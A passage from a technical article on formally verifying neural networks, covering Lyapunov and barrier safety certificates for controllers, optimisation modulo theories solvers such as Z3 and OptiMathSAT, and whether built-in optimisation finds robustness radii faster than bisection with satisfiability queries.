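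The remaining region is often not a box. Suppose the only unproved points in the square are those with x1 + x2 > 1, which form a triangle. Relaxed clipping replaces the triangle with the smallest box around it, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. This takes very little time, but the box includes points that were already proved, such as (0, 0). Complete clipping keeps the inequality x1 + x2 > 1 and uses it when computing the bounds of individual neurons. A special-purpose GPU routine does this in 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with about 2.5 seconds for the linear programming solver Gurobi.

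Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96 per cent but the running time by only 27 per cent, because it does more work on each box. On another benchmark, nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time.

Harder control problems need far more boxes. On one quadrotor task, α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to finish within three days. Relaxed clipping succeeded after 2.6 billion subproblems and about 58 hours, and complete clipping succeeded after 1.1 billion subproblems and 22 hours. The query covered only the very thin shell of states where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, but this shell curves through six dimensions, so straight-sided boxes fit it badly.

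The number of parameters explains little of this difficulty. VGG16 has half a million times as many parameters as LSNC-ReLU, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries, some of which change a single pixel. A Lyapunov query, by contrast, covers a large part of the state space, and cutting each of six input ranges into 32 pieces gives 1.07 billion boxes. The Lyapunov condition can also hold by a very small margin. In the one-dimensional example, a step lowers V by 0.5|x| near the target and by 1 − 0.5|x| near the edge, and both amounts shrink to zero. A solver needs very tight bounds in both places, however few neurons the network has.

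### Barrier conditions

A system can be safe without settling at a target. For safety alone, a barrier condition is enough. It uses a function h to define a set of states, those with h(x) ≤ 0. Every state in the set must be within the safety limits, and the system must never leave the set, so h(x) ≤ 0 must imply h(x′) ≤ 0. In the one-dimensional example, h(x) = |x| − 2 meets the second requirement. A machine that starts at x = 2 breaks the Lyapunov condition because it never returns to its target, but it never goes past 2.

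The cersyve benchmark tests conditions of this kind for control tasks with two to six state dimensions. Ladner and colleagues list networks of about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each network combines the certificate h with the controller, the physics and the safety limits, so an ordinary network verifier can check the whole problem as a single network. Every query covers the entire bounded state space, whereas most image queries cover a small region around one image.

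### Separating the physics from the network

Lyapunov and barrier queries still include a model of the physical system. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer remove that model from the query with a method called VerSAILLE. They point out that a cruise controller must be safe however long the trip is, so a proof that covers only a few seconds is often not enough.

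VerSAILLE starts from a control envelope, a rule for which actions are permitted in each state. Someone first proves, in a logic designed for programs that interact with physical systems, that any controller obeying the envelope is safe forever. This proof can use existing results from control theory and does not involve the network. The proof also supplies an invariant, a condition that stays true as long as the controller obeys the envelope.

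Here is a simplified version of their cruise-control example. The car ahead drives at constant speed, the gap is d metres, and the car behind is closing it at v metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the network g chooses an acceleration a once a second. The invariant is d > v²/10, which means that the gap is longer than the distance needed to stop closing it. An action is permitted if the invariant will still hold one second later. As long as the cars are still closing at that point, this means

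d > v + a/2 + (v + a)²/10.

At v = 10, full braking (a = −5) requires a gap of more than 10 metres, which the invariant already guarantees. Coasting requires more than 20 metres, and accelerating at 2 requires more than 25.4. At a gap of 22 metres, the network may therefore brake or coast but may not accelerate at 2. The query looks for a state in which it breaks the rule:

```
States to check:     d > v²/10
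Controller:          a = g(d, v)
Forbidden outcome:   d ≤ v + a/2 + (v + a)²/10
```

This query includes no later steps or differential equations. If the solver returns UNSAT, safety follows by induction, because the invariant holds at the start, the network always chooses a permitted action, and every permitted action preserves the invariant for another second.

The query contains squares and products, which standard network verifiers don't accept. Teuber and colleagues handle them with a second method, Mosaic, which bounds the nonlinear constraints with linear ones and passes the resulting queries to an existing verifier. When the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic uses exact arithmetic to check the surrounding region, where the network is linear. With the two methods, the researchers proved that a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft is safe for unlimited time in some scenarios,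 and listed the regions of failure in others.

A SAT result shows that the network can choose an action outside the envelope, but the system may still be safe because the envelope may be stricter than necessary. The method also depends on a proof that staying inside the envelope keeps the system safe, and on the real car behaving like the one in the proof.

### How large is the safe region?

Control engineers often want to know the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system settles at its target. In the one-dimensional example, this is every x between −2 and 2. The query with c2 = 1.9 returns UNSAT and the query with c2 = 2.1 returns SAT, which shows only that the limit for V lies between those numbers.

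Some of the ARCH-COMP teams were in effect also looking for a quantity, the size of the largest starting set they could verify. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor when six of its state variables started anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, but could when the range was −0.004 to 0.004. CORA verified the pole on a cart after its team reduced each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original volume. Neither result shows how much larger the starting set could have been.

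A user can search for the largest provable level c by halving the remaining range with each query, because a proof for one level also covers every lower level. But for a quadrotor with a larger region of attraction, *Clip-and-Verify* reports a single proof that took 29 hours, and ten queries of that length would take 12 days.

Even the largest c does not measure the region's size, because doubling V doubles c but leaves the region unchanged. To compare two controllers with different Lyapunov functions, an engineer would need the volume of each certified region or the probability that the system starts inside it.

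## What optimisation modulo theories is and how its solvers work

For the one-dimensional machine, two satisfiability queries showed only that the upper limit for V lies between 1.9 and 2.1. A single optimisation problem gives the exact limit by finding the smallest V(x), at or above the lower limit of 0.1, at which a step fails to reduce V. This minimum is 2, so V falls from every state where V(x) is at least 0.1 and below 2.

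Optimisation modulo theories (OMT) extends an SMT formula with an objective, a quantity for the solver to maximise or minimise.

### Objective, order and formula

The most general definition comes from Tsiskaridze, Barrett and Tinelli (2024), in *Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories*. A problem has three parts:

- an objective term t, which is the quantity to optimise;
- a strict partial order ≺ on the values of t, where a ≺ b means that a is better than b;
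- a formula φ, which every solution has to satisfy.

One solution dominates another if its value of t is better. A solution is optimal if no other solution dominates it. The order is strict because no value is better than itself, and partial because two different values may be incomparable, with neither better than the other. If no value is better than any other, every solution is optimal and the problem is ordinary SMT.

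To find the worst output of the running example, let t be y, let a ≺ b mean a > b, and let φ be the original constraints without the forbidden-output line. Every point on the right-hand edge of the input square, from (1, −1) to (1, 1), is optimal because it gives y = 2, the largest possible value. When the order ranks every pair of different values, as ">" does, the best value is unique, but any number of solutions may reach it.

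### MaxSMT and mixed-integer programming

MaxSMT is a close relative of OMT in which the user supplies soft constraints, each with a weight. The solver must satisfy all the ordinary (hard) constraints, and it maximises the total weight of the soft constraints that also hold.

Soft constraints suit questions about which inputs have to change before a network fails. Suppose the normal input of the running example is (0, 0). The user makes y > 1.5 a hard constraint and gives the soft constraints x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 a weight of 1 each. If x1 = 0 then y = |x2|, which never exceeds 1, so x1 has to change for y to exceed 1.5. The solver can keep x2 = 0 and return (1, 0), which violates only the soft constraint x1 = 0, for a total weight of 1. With one soft constraint per pixel, the same method finds a misclassified image that differs from the original in as few pixels as possible.

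OMT with real-valued objectives can express any MaxSMT problem by maximising the total weight of the satisfied soft constraints. Sebastiani (2013), in *A Modular Approach to MaxSMT*, notes that MaxSMT cannot express every such OMT problem. A finite list of soft constraints has only finitely many possible totals, while a real-valued objective such as y can take any value between 0 and 2. When the objective is a bit-vector, however, OMT can be translated into MaxSMT. Bjørner and Phan, in *νZ*, maximise a 4-bit number by making "this bit is 1" a soft constraint for each bit, with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. Finding the largest output of a quantised network is therefore a MaxSMT problem.

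Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), the exact method with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU, also optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. It has no "or", so the 0-or-1 variable r takes its place. With l and u as the limits on z, as in the triangle relaxation, the usual constraints are:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·r

h ≤ z − l(1 − r)

Setting r = 1 forces h = z, and r = 0 forces h = 0. The encoding needs the bounds l and u in advance, and loose bounds make the solver's relaxation loose. An OMT formula keeps the "or" between the two cases, so it does not need l and u. It can also use other theories, such as bit-vectors.

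For a ReLU network with bounded inputs, the OMT and MILP formulations have the same maximum, but their solvers differ in how they search and do arithmetic. The leading commercial MILP solvers use floating-point numbers, while Z3 uses exact fractions for linear problems.

The main argument for OMT in *νZ* (Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein, 2015) is convenience. The paper's example is a warehouse planner at Microsoft that assigns shipments to trucks. Frozen food needs a cooled truck and must not travel with chemicals. Users keep adding rules like these, which are easier to write in logic than as inequalities.

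### Several objectives at once

A user may want to optimise more than one quantity. The definition still applies if t is a list of values and the order is defined on such lists.

In a lexicographic problem, the objectives have priorities. In the running example, the designer might first maximise y and then minimise |x2| among the inputs that tie. The solver finds that the maximum of y is 2, adds y = 2 as a constraint, and minimises |x2| along the right-hand edge of the square, which leaves only (1, 0).

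A Pareto problem sets no priorities among its objectives. One solution dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and worse on none. Let r be the size of a disturbance from (0, 0), measured as the larger of |x1| and |x2|, and suppose the designer wants to find small disturbances that produce large outputs. A disturbance of size r can raise y to at most 2r, so the optimal pairs (r, y) are (r, 2r) for every r from 0 to 1. For example, y cannot exceed 1.5 unless r exceeds 0.75. Z3 lists Pareto solutions one at a time. This works for whole numbers, and Bjørner and colleagues give an example with exactly 11 solutions, but here the list would never end because r can take infinitely many values.

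A min-max problem minimises the largest of several quantities. Suppose a user wants to know whether any allowed change to a photograph of a cat makes a classifier label it "dog". The solver subtracts the score for "dog" from the score for each other label and minimises the largest difference. If the minimum is negative, some allowed image makes "dog" the top label. Sebastiani and Trentin, in *OPTIMATHSAT*, reduce this to a single objective by adding a variable m, requiring every difference to be at most m, and minimising m.

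Box optimisation optimises several objectives separately over the same formula in one run. A user could maximise and minimise every weighted sum in a network this way to get each neuron's exact range. Handling the objectives together lets the solver reuse what it learns from one for the others.

### Searching for the optimum

The simplest algorithm, linear search, uses an SMT solver to find any solution, adds a constraint that the next one must be better, and repeats until the solver returns UNSAT. The last solution found is optimal.

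On the running example, the solver might first return (0.5, 0), where y = 1. The next query adds y > 1, and the solver might return a point with y = 1.5. Later queries might give 1.75 and then 1.875. Every answer is correct and better than the one before, but the search may never reach 2. Tsiskaridze and colleagues prove that the search ends if the possible values of t contain no infinite sequence of improvements. For instance, an 8-bit output has only 256 possible values, so linear search can improve on its first solution at most 255 times.

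Binary search keeps a lower and an upper limit on the maximum and tests a value halfway between them. The point (0.5, 0) gives a lower limit of 1, and interval arithmetic gave an upper limit of 4:

```
y > 2.5       UNSAT    maximum is between 1 and 2.5
y > 1.75      SAT      maximum is between 1.75 and 2.5
y > 2.125     UNSAT    maximum is between 1.75 and 2.125
y > 1.9375    SAT      maximum is between 1.9375 and 2.125
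```

Each query halves the gap. After 20 queries it is about three millionths wide, which may be precise enough for an engineer, but it never reaches zero. Even if one of the SAT answers were a point with y = 2, the upper limit would stay above 2, and each further query would only halve its distance from 2. Sebastiani and Trentin compare this to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise.

OMT solvers for linear arithmetic avoid the problem by finding the exact maximum within each Boolean case. The full procedure is:

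1. Find any solution, and note which choices it makes.
2. Use simplex to maximise the objective with those choices fixed.
3. Require the objective to be better than this maximum, and return to step 1.
4. When the answer is UNSAT, report the last maximum.

On the running example it takes two rounds:

```
Any solution                            (0.5, 0)    y = 1
Maximise y with both ReLUs active       (1, 1)      y = 2
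Any solution with y > 2                 UNSAT       maximum is exactly 2
```

Simplex returns (1, 1) rather than (1, 0) because it moves between the corners of the region it searches. With both ReLUs active, this region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The loop always ends if the objective has a finite bound in every case, because each round permanently rules out one of finitely many combinations of choices. But to return the final UNSAT, the solver must prove that y ≤ 2 for every allowed input, which is an ordinary verification query with the tightest bound that holds. Sebastiani and Trentin report that proving UNSAT typically takes much longer than finding one more solution.

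OptiMathSAT combines binary search with simplex. It does best when it alternates linear and binary steps, starting with a linear one. It runs the whole loop inside the solver's Boolean search instead of calling the solver repeatedly from outside. This is reportedly faster, but harder to maintain.

Bjørner and Phan tried to extract tighter upper limits from the UNSAT answers in a binary search. When Z3 refutes y > 2.5, its proof combines linear constraints in each case, and the same combinations often give a limit below 2.5. In the running example, every case of the earlier proof showed that y ≤ 2, so a single refutation could lower the upper limit from 4 to 2. In their experiments, however, binary search with this change did worse than the plain procedure above, because Z3 spent so long refuting limits that were too high.

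SMT solvers usually fix the truth value of every inequality in the formula, including some that are not needed to satisfy the formula. The method in *Exploiting Partial Assignments in Optimization Modulo Theories* (Masina and Sebastiani, 2025) drops the unnecessary ones before optimising, which gives simplex a larger region to search. In one of the paper's examples, where the goal is to maximise 2x, simplex reaches 6 when all the inequalities are fixed, 8 after the solver drops one, and 12, the true maximum, after it drops another.

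On 1,520 planning problems with a limit of 20 minutes each, this reduced the number of timeouts from 246 to 211. No version finished any of 100 other problems about packing rectangles into a strip, but a version that chose carefully which inequalities to drop found much better packings in the time available. When an OMT solver runs out of time, it can still return the best solution so far. For a network, that solution would be a real input with a known output, so it would prove that the worst case is at least that bad, but not how much worse it could be.

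### Objectives with no best value

Some problems have solutions but no optimal one. In the running example, y can grow without limit if the designer leaves out the input ranges.

An objective can also approach a limit that no solution reaches. Suppose the designer asks for the smallest disturbance r that makes y exceed 1.5. Every r above 0.75 is large enough, but at r = 0.75, y only equals 1.5. The disturbance can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0.75, but there is no smallest one.

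Z3 handles both situations by extending the numbers that simplex works with. Bjørner and Phan describe values of the form

a·∞ + b + c·ε,

where ∞ is larger than every ordinary number and ε is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The strict inequality y > 1.5 becomes y ≥ 1.5 + ε, and the smallest disturbance comes out as 0.75 + ε/2. To detect an unbounded objective, Z3 first checks whether the formula has a solution with y ≥ ∞.

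### OptiMathSAT and Z3's optimiser

Robert Nieuwenhuis and Albert Oliveras introduced the problem in 2006, with costs that depended on true-or-false choices. In *Optimization in SMT with LA(Q) Cost Functions* (2012), Sebastiani and Tomasi extended it to linear objectives over rational numbers, the kind needed to maximise a network's output. Their work at the University of Trento became part of OptiMathSAT, which is built on the solver MathSAT. Microsoft's optimiser νZ followed in 2014 as part of Z3. Bjørner and Phan explain that Z3's users had until then been writing their own search loops around the solver.

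Both tools handle linear objectives over integers and reals, as well as bit-vectors. Masina and Sebastiani also cite a method for floating-point numbers, the arithmetic that most deployed networks use. The main differences, according to the tools' own papers, are these:

| | Z3 | OptiMathSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in ways to combine objectives | Lexicographic, Pareto, box | Lexicographic, box, min-max, weighted sums |
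| Default for several objectives | Lexicographic | Box |
| Soft constraints | Optimised automatically | Optimised only on request |

A solver's default way of combining objectives can change the answer without warning. Suppose a file for the running example has two objectives, to maximise y and to minimise x1, but doesn't specify how to combine them. By default, Z3 maximises y first, which gives y = 2, and then finds the smallest x1 that still gives y = 2, which is 1. OptiMathSAT optimises the two objectives separately by default and gives −1 for x1.

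Z3 is open source, but according to its *Download* page, OptiMathSAT is for research and evaluation only, and commercial use requires written permission.

### A proposed standard

SMT-LIB, the common language of SMT solvers, has no official commands for optimisation. At a workshop in Glasgow in August 2025, Tsiskaridze, Reynolds and colleagues, in *A Proposal for an OMT Extension to SMT-LIB*, set out a possible extension based on the three-part definition above. In their syntax, a user could maximise the output of the running example like this:

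```
(set-option :enable-omt true)
; the network and its input ranges go here
(define-objective worst OBJECTIVE_MAX y)
(optimize-sat worst)
(get-value (worst))
```

The solver should answer "optimal" and report the value 2. The proposal has five other answers:

- **limit-optimal:** no best solution exists, but the one returned can be improved by only a limited amount.
- **unbounded:** solutions can improve without limit.
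- **non-optimal:** the solver found a solution but could not establish any of the above, perhaps because it ran out of time.
- **unsat:** the constraints have no solution at all.
- **unknown:** the solver found no solution and could not prove that none exists.

The proposal also includes commands for soft constraints, for all the combinations of objectives described earlier, and for requesting another optimal solution.

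It argues for a standard largely because OMT solvers are hard to compare without one. Researchers cannot easily share test problems or build a library of them without a common format, so comparisons between OMT solvers are much weaker than those between SMT solvers or network verifiers. Each group tends to assemble its own collection. Bjørner and colleagues reported in 2015 that Z3 solved all 2,435 linear problems from the tests of an earlier tool, Symba. That result is weak evidence of how Z3 would perform on Masina and Sebastiani's planning problems, and neither collection consists of neural networks.

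### Nonlinear objectives

The simplex step works only when both the objective and the constraints are linear. Incremental linearisation handles polynomials by adding linear constraints to a linear problem as they are needed. Bigarella, Cimatti and colleagues extended this method to optimisation in *Optimization Modulo Non-Linear Arithmetic via Incremental Linearization*.

The method suits optimisation because the maximum of the linear problem is always an upper limit on the true maximum. For the product network, the two facts from the earlier proof give an upper limit of 1. Running the network at (1, 0) gives a lower limit of 1, so the maximum is 1.

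The two limits do not always meet. With x2 = 0, for instance, the largest x1 that keeps the product network's output at or below 0.5 is √0.5, which is irrational. A solver that reports values as fractions can only approximate it, and under the proposed standard it might have to return "non-optimal".

FBK, a research institute in Trento, published an experimental evaluation with the paper. It compares OptiMathSAT, using linear and binary search, with Z3 version 4.8.10, so users have at least two tools to try on polynomial problems. However, Z3's optimiser was not designed around such problems. Bjørner and Phan note that their basic MaxSMT method used a core that did not include Z3's separate solver for real polynomials.

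With tanh, sines or exponentials, a user can still search for the maximum by binary search, using a solver such as dReal. An UNSAT answer proves an upper bound on the maximum, and running the network on a concrete input gives a lower bound. For the tanh version of the running example, we already have a proof that y never exceeds 1.6 and an output of about 1.523 at (1, 0), so the maximum lies between these two values, a range of less than 0.08.

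## Would optimisation scale better on neural networks?

In principle, an OMT solver can find the largest output of any ReLU network with bounded inputs. Whether it can do this for larger networks than a satisfiability solver can verify is another matter. The argument that it can makes three claims:

1. Many safety questions ask for a quantity, which a yes-or-no answer does not give.
2. Finding a quantity through separate yes-or-no queries repeats work.
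3. An optimiser computes bounds as it searches, which help it decide where to look next and give the user a partial answer if time runs out.

Researchers have defended each of these claims, though mostly in work on optimisation in general rather than on OMT solvers.

### Safety questions about quantities

*Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of question. The first is how extreme a network's output can get over a given set of inputs. For example, if every pixel of a camera image may be wrong by up to 5 per cent, how far could a car's steering wheel turn by mistake? The second is what smallest change to an input would produce a specified bad output, such as a classifier mistaking a person for a stop sign.

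The robustness radius is the distance to the nearest failure. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the radii within which a violation exists. This avoids the earlier problem that a strict inequality may leave no smallest disturbance.

A query at a single radius can hide large differences in robustness. Strong and colleagues computed the smallest changes that made a digit classifier give a particular wrong label. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 was enough for one image, while another image on the same network needed a change of 0.048. A query at a radius of 0.05 would return SAT for both.

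In the running example, suppose the normal input is (0, 0) and the designer forbids outputs of 1.5 or more. As before, the size of a disturbance is the larger of |x1| and |x2|. The largest output within radius r is 2r, so the nearest failure is 0.75 away, for instance at (0.75, 0). A user who has only a satisfiability solver can locate it by bisecting the range from 0 to 1:

| Radius tested | Largest output within it | Answer | Nearest failure is between |
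|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | UNSAT | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | SAT | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | UNSAT | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | 1.375 | UNSAT | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 0.7188 | 1.4375 | UNSAT | 0.7188 and 0.75 |
| 0.7344 | 1.4688 | UNSAT | 0.7344 and 0.75 |
| 0.7422 | 1.4844 | UNSAT | 0.7422 and 0.75 |

After seven queries the user knows the radius to within 0.01.

Researchers still use binary search, which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) calls a natural and common method. The paper's version starts with an upper limit of 0.01, raises the limit until verification fails, and then bisects for a fixed number of rounds. If the verifier is incomplete, a search like this finds only the largest radius that the verifier can prove, which may be well below the true one.

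The answer to many safety questions is a quantity, but bisection with repeated satisfiability checks can find it too. The case for an optimiser depends on whether it needs less computation than bisection.

### Reusing clauses from earlier queries

The seven queries above concern the same network and nearly the same inputs, but a typical verifier starts each one from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues changed Marabou so that it keeps its conflict clauses from one query to the next.

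A clause learned in one query is not always true in another. Their condition for reuse is that the new query must be a refinement of the old one, which means that:

- both queries are about the same network;
- every input allowed in the new query was allowed in the old one;
- every output forbidden in the new query was forbidden in the old one.

This is enough because any solution of the new query with a given combination of active and inactive ReLUs also solves the old query. So if the old query has no solution with that combination, the new query has none either.

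Raising an objective threshold always meets the condition. If an OMT solver looks for y > 1 and finds an output of 1.5, it next looks for y > 1.5. The allowed inputs are the same and every output above 1.5 is also above 1, so the solver can keep all its clauses. The same is true when it minimises a distance, because each new limit shrinks the set of allowed inputs.

Lowering a threshold can make a clause false. In the running example, an earlier proof that y cannot exceed 2.5 produced the clause "h2 is active". If the next query is whether y can exceed 1.75, that clause would wrongly exclude the input (0.95, 1), where h2 is inactive and y = 1.95.

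This limits what a binary search can reuse. Every UNSAT answer in the table above, such as the one at 0.5, sends the search to larger radii, which are not refinements, so the search can't reuse the clauses from that query. It can reuse clauses only from the query at 0.75, which returned SAT. In general, a bisection for the radius can reuse clauses only from queries that found a violation or ran out of time. An OMT solver that only raises its threshold avoids this problem because its only UNSAT answer comes at the end. But its earlier searches stop as soon as they find a solution, so they may not have learned many clauses.

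Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks that they could time directly:

| Task | Average time without reuse | Average time with reuse | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius of 1,000 digit images, to within 0.001 | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 1.35 |
| 491 Lyapunov queries for spacecraft docking, with input splitting | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 1.92 |

The paper's headline figure of 1.9 comes from the docking queries, which do not involve optimisation. When a query timed out, the program split the query's input region in half and tried each half separately. Both halves are refinements of the original query, so everything learned while solving the original carries over to them.

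The radius search is a better indication of how optimisation would scale, and its gains from reuse were smaller. Reuse raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. Marabou recorded an average of 107 clauses per image, but these led to only about eight deductions. Longer clauses apply less often, and this version did not shorten them.

The third task was to find a set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign classifier's decision, whatever the remaining pixels are. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse. On those 70, reuse barely changed the average size of the set (844 features, compared with 849 without reuse), but it usually helped the program reach a small set sooner.

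Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers can also reuse work. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the open-source solver SYMPHONY the search tree and extra constraints from an earlier query. All of this remains valid when the radius shrinks, but some of it may not when the radius grows. They also tried reuse between images and between networks. Reuse reduced the running time in most cases and let the solver finish some queries that had timed out from scratch. They chose SYMPHONY because its reuse can be inspected, not for its speed, so it is unclear how much a leading verifier would gain.

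The second claim is therefore correct, but the savings measured so far are less than twofold, and they do not require an OMT solver.

### Using bounds to guide the search

An optimiser that runs out of time can return both its best solution so far and the best bound it has proved. For the running example, one relaxation and one test point are enough to show that the largest value of the output y lies between 2 and 3. A designer who needs y to stay below 3.5 does not need a tighter bound.

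A solver can also use bounds to choose which case to examine next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier called Oliva that does this. Oliva scores each open case by how far the computed bound lies on the wrong side of the limit and how many ReLUs the solver has already fixed, then examines the cases with the highest scores first. The score includes the number of fixed ReLUs because a bad bound is more likely to be a real violation when little approximation remains. A second version sometimes picks a lower-scoring case to guard against misleading scores.

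On 690 image queries, both versions had a median speedup of about 2.2 times over the same verifier without the scores, and the largest speedup was about 80 times. On one CIFAR-10 network with 173 queries, the two versions solved 154 and 159, while the unmodified verifier solved 42 and α,β-CROWN solved 58. The tests ran on an eight-core computer, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because its bounding method is designed for GPUs. On the digit networks, the median gain was under 20 per cent.

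Oliva helped most when the property was false. This makes sense because checking cases in a good order can find a violation early, whereas a proof has to cover every case regardless of order.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds in a way that can speed up proofs too. As a solver fixes more ReLUs along a branch of its search tree, the bound nearly always improves until it is tight enough to prove the property for that branch. The paper's tool, BMiner, estimates how many more ReLUs it has to fix and fixes them together. For example, suppose the bound is 0.9 short of what a proof needs, and fixing two ReLUs reduces the shortfall to 0.7. At that rate of 0.1 per ReLU, BMiner would fix seven more at once, making nine in total, and correct the estimate if it is wrong. On 500 queries, this reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per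 cent.

Both tools answer yes-or-no queries. The third claim is right that the size of a bound is useful information, but a satisfiability solver can use it without becoming an optimiser.

### What an exact optimum costs

Knowing a network's maximum output is enough to decide whether the output stays within any given limit. In the running example, the maximum is 2, so y ≤ 1.5 is false, while y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ 4 are true. Finding the maximum must therefore be at least as hard as answering the hardest of these queries.

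The hardest queries tend to be those with the smallest margin. In the running example, the triangle relaxation proves y ≤ 3 without splitting, but y ≤ 2 requires three cases. Likewise, in the radius search, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 3r on the output at radius r, which rules out an output of 1.5 whenever r is below 0.5. From 0.5 up to 0.75, the property still holds, but the solver has to split to prove it.

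Larger networks show the same pattern. Bosman and colleagues note that running times tend to become prohibitive close to the radius at which the answer changes. Troxell and colleagues use this to build difficult tests. They compute a network's exact robustness radius with mixed-integer programming, then set the query's radius just below it, so the property holds by a very small margin. Bisection moves towards this difficult region with every query, and an exact optimiser has to prove a bound with no margin.

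If a property is false, asking for the worst violation can add a lot of unnecessary work by turning an easy query into a difficult one. In the running example, the search for y > 1.5 can stop at the first violation, such as (1, 0), but an optimiser has to continue until it proves that no input gives more than 2. Troxell and colleagues observe that gradient attacks often expose violations quickly and that the difficult queries are those where the property holds.

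The time an optimiser can save compared with bisection is also limited. Bisecting a range of width R to a precision of δ takes about log2(R/δ) queries, which is 7 for a precision of one hundredth of the range and 20 for one millionth. The bisection in the table takes at most seven times as long as its hardest query. An exact optimiser has to settle that query too, so if both methods use the same techniques for bounding and splitting, the optimiser can be at most about seven times as fast. In the worst case, each additional unstable ReLU doubles the work, so a sevenfold speedup would allow fewer than three more unstable ReLUs in the same time.

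One exception, at least in theory, is verifiers that compute the exact set of possible outputs as a collection of convex pieces. Checking a property with ten limits can take ten linear programs per piece, while maximising one quantity takes only one. Strong and colleagues suggest that optimisation could sometimes be faster than verification for these tools. The main difficulty remains, because the number of pieces can still grow exponentially.

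Stopping early makes optimisation more practical, and its defenders can argue that users rarely need the exact optimum. An engineer may be satisfied to know that the largest steering error is between 4 and 5 degrees, and stopping at a gap of that size avoids the most difficult part of the proof. But a bisection can stop early too, so this doesn't make optimisation faster than bisection.

### Verifiers that already optimise

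*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan et al., 2017) showed that verification and optimisation are almost the same procedure. The method adds a final layer to the network that computes the margin by which the property holds. For the requirement y ≤ 2.5, the margin is 2.5 − y. The property is true if the smallest margin over all allowed inputs is at least zero.

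A branch-and-bound optimiser finds the smallest margin by keeping track of the lowest value found so far and discarding any case whose lower bound is above it. Bunel and colleagues turn the optimiser into a verifier by starting that value at zero instead of infinity. It then discards every case in which the margin is certainly positive, and stops if it finds a negative margin.

A verifier can stop earlier than an optimiser when the limit is generous. For y ≤ 3.5, the triangle relaxation proves a margin of at least 0.5, which is enough for the verifier, but the optimiser keeps splitting until it has proved that the smallest margin is 1.5.

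Bunel and colleagues describe Reluplex and Ehlers's solver, two of the best-known SMT-based verifiers, as special cases of this procedure. The optimisation view has since become standard. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), for instance, defines a complete verifier as an algorithm that computes the minimum exactly. In practice, tools such as α,β-CROWN stop as soon as they have determined its sign.

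So network verifiers already use optimisation. Adopting OMT would replace a bounding method designed for neural networks with a general-purpose solver, and supporters of OMT would have to explain why that solver would be better.

### Logical conditions and mixed variables

This may be because OMT accepts problems that are awkward for other optimisers, such as formulas with many "or"s, which MILP has to encode indirectly.

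This advantage is weaker than it looks for properties of a network's output, because Bunel and colleagues show that extra layers can represent any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities. Suppose a property requires y1 ≤ 1 or y2 ≤ 1. It holds when the larger of the margins 1 − y1 and 1 − y2 is at least zero. A max-pooling layer, which many image networks already contain, can compute the larger margin. For "and", the network takes the smaller margin instead. An ordinary verifier can then treat the whole property as a single output.

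The case for OMT is stronger when a problem mixes different kinds of variable or arithmetic. Quantised networks, which need bit-vectors, are one example. Another is a design problem that combines real numbers, whole numbers and categories, with rules such as "the first setting is 4, or it is 8 and the second setting is above 3". Such problems are easy to write down in OMT but may still be slow to solve, particularly if they contain a large network.

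### Turning Marabou into an optimiser

In the most informative experiment on integrated optimisation, Strong and colleagues compared two ways of finding an optimum with the 2021 version of Marabou. In one, a separate program ran Marabou repeatedly, bisecting the range containing the optimum until the gap between its bounds was below 0.0001. The other, MarabouOpt, built the objective into Marabou's search.

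MarabouOpt maximises the objective over a linear relaxation of each case. If the result is no better than the best output found so far, it discards the case. If the relaxed solution satisfies every ReLU exactly, it is the true optimum for that case. Otherwise, MarabouOpt splits on another ReLU. In the paper's example, the first relaxation gives an upper bound of 20. Splitting on one ReLU gives one case with a bound of 17 and another with no solutions. Splitting the case with a bound of 17 gives an actual network output of 9 and a case with a bound of 7. Since 7 is less than 9, the maximum is 9.

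The third tool in the comparison was MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming. The 785 problems came from three sources: the ACAS Xu networks, networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a small image, and digit classifiers with up to 800 ReLUs. Each tool had two hours per problem on one processor. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Problems | Marabou with bisection | MarabouOpt | MIPVerify |
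|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nearest failure (225) | 123 | 174 | 138 |
| ACAS Xu, largest output (180) | 82 | 97 | 90 |
| Taxiway position, largest output (180) | 120 | 126 | 180 |
| Digits, nearest failure (200) | 29 | 14 | 61 |
| Total (785) | 354 | 411 | 469 |

Building the objective into the search helped on three of the four sets. On the taxiway networks, MarabouOpt averaged 49 seconds per solved problem and the bisection averaged 169. On the ACAS Xu output problems, the averages were 638 and 1,310 seconds. The two methods solved slightly different sets of problems, so the speedups are only approximate, but they are the size one would expect from avoiding repeated queries.

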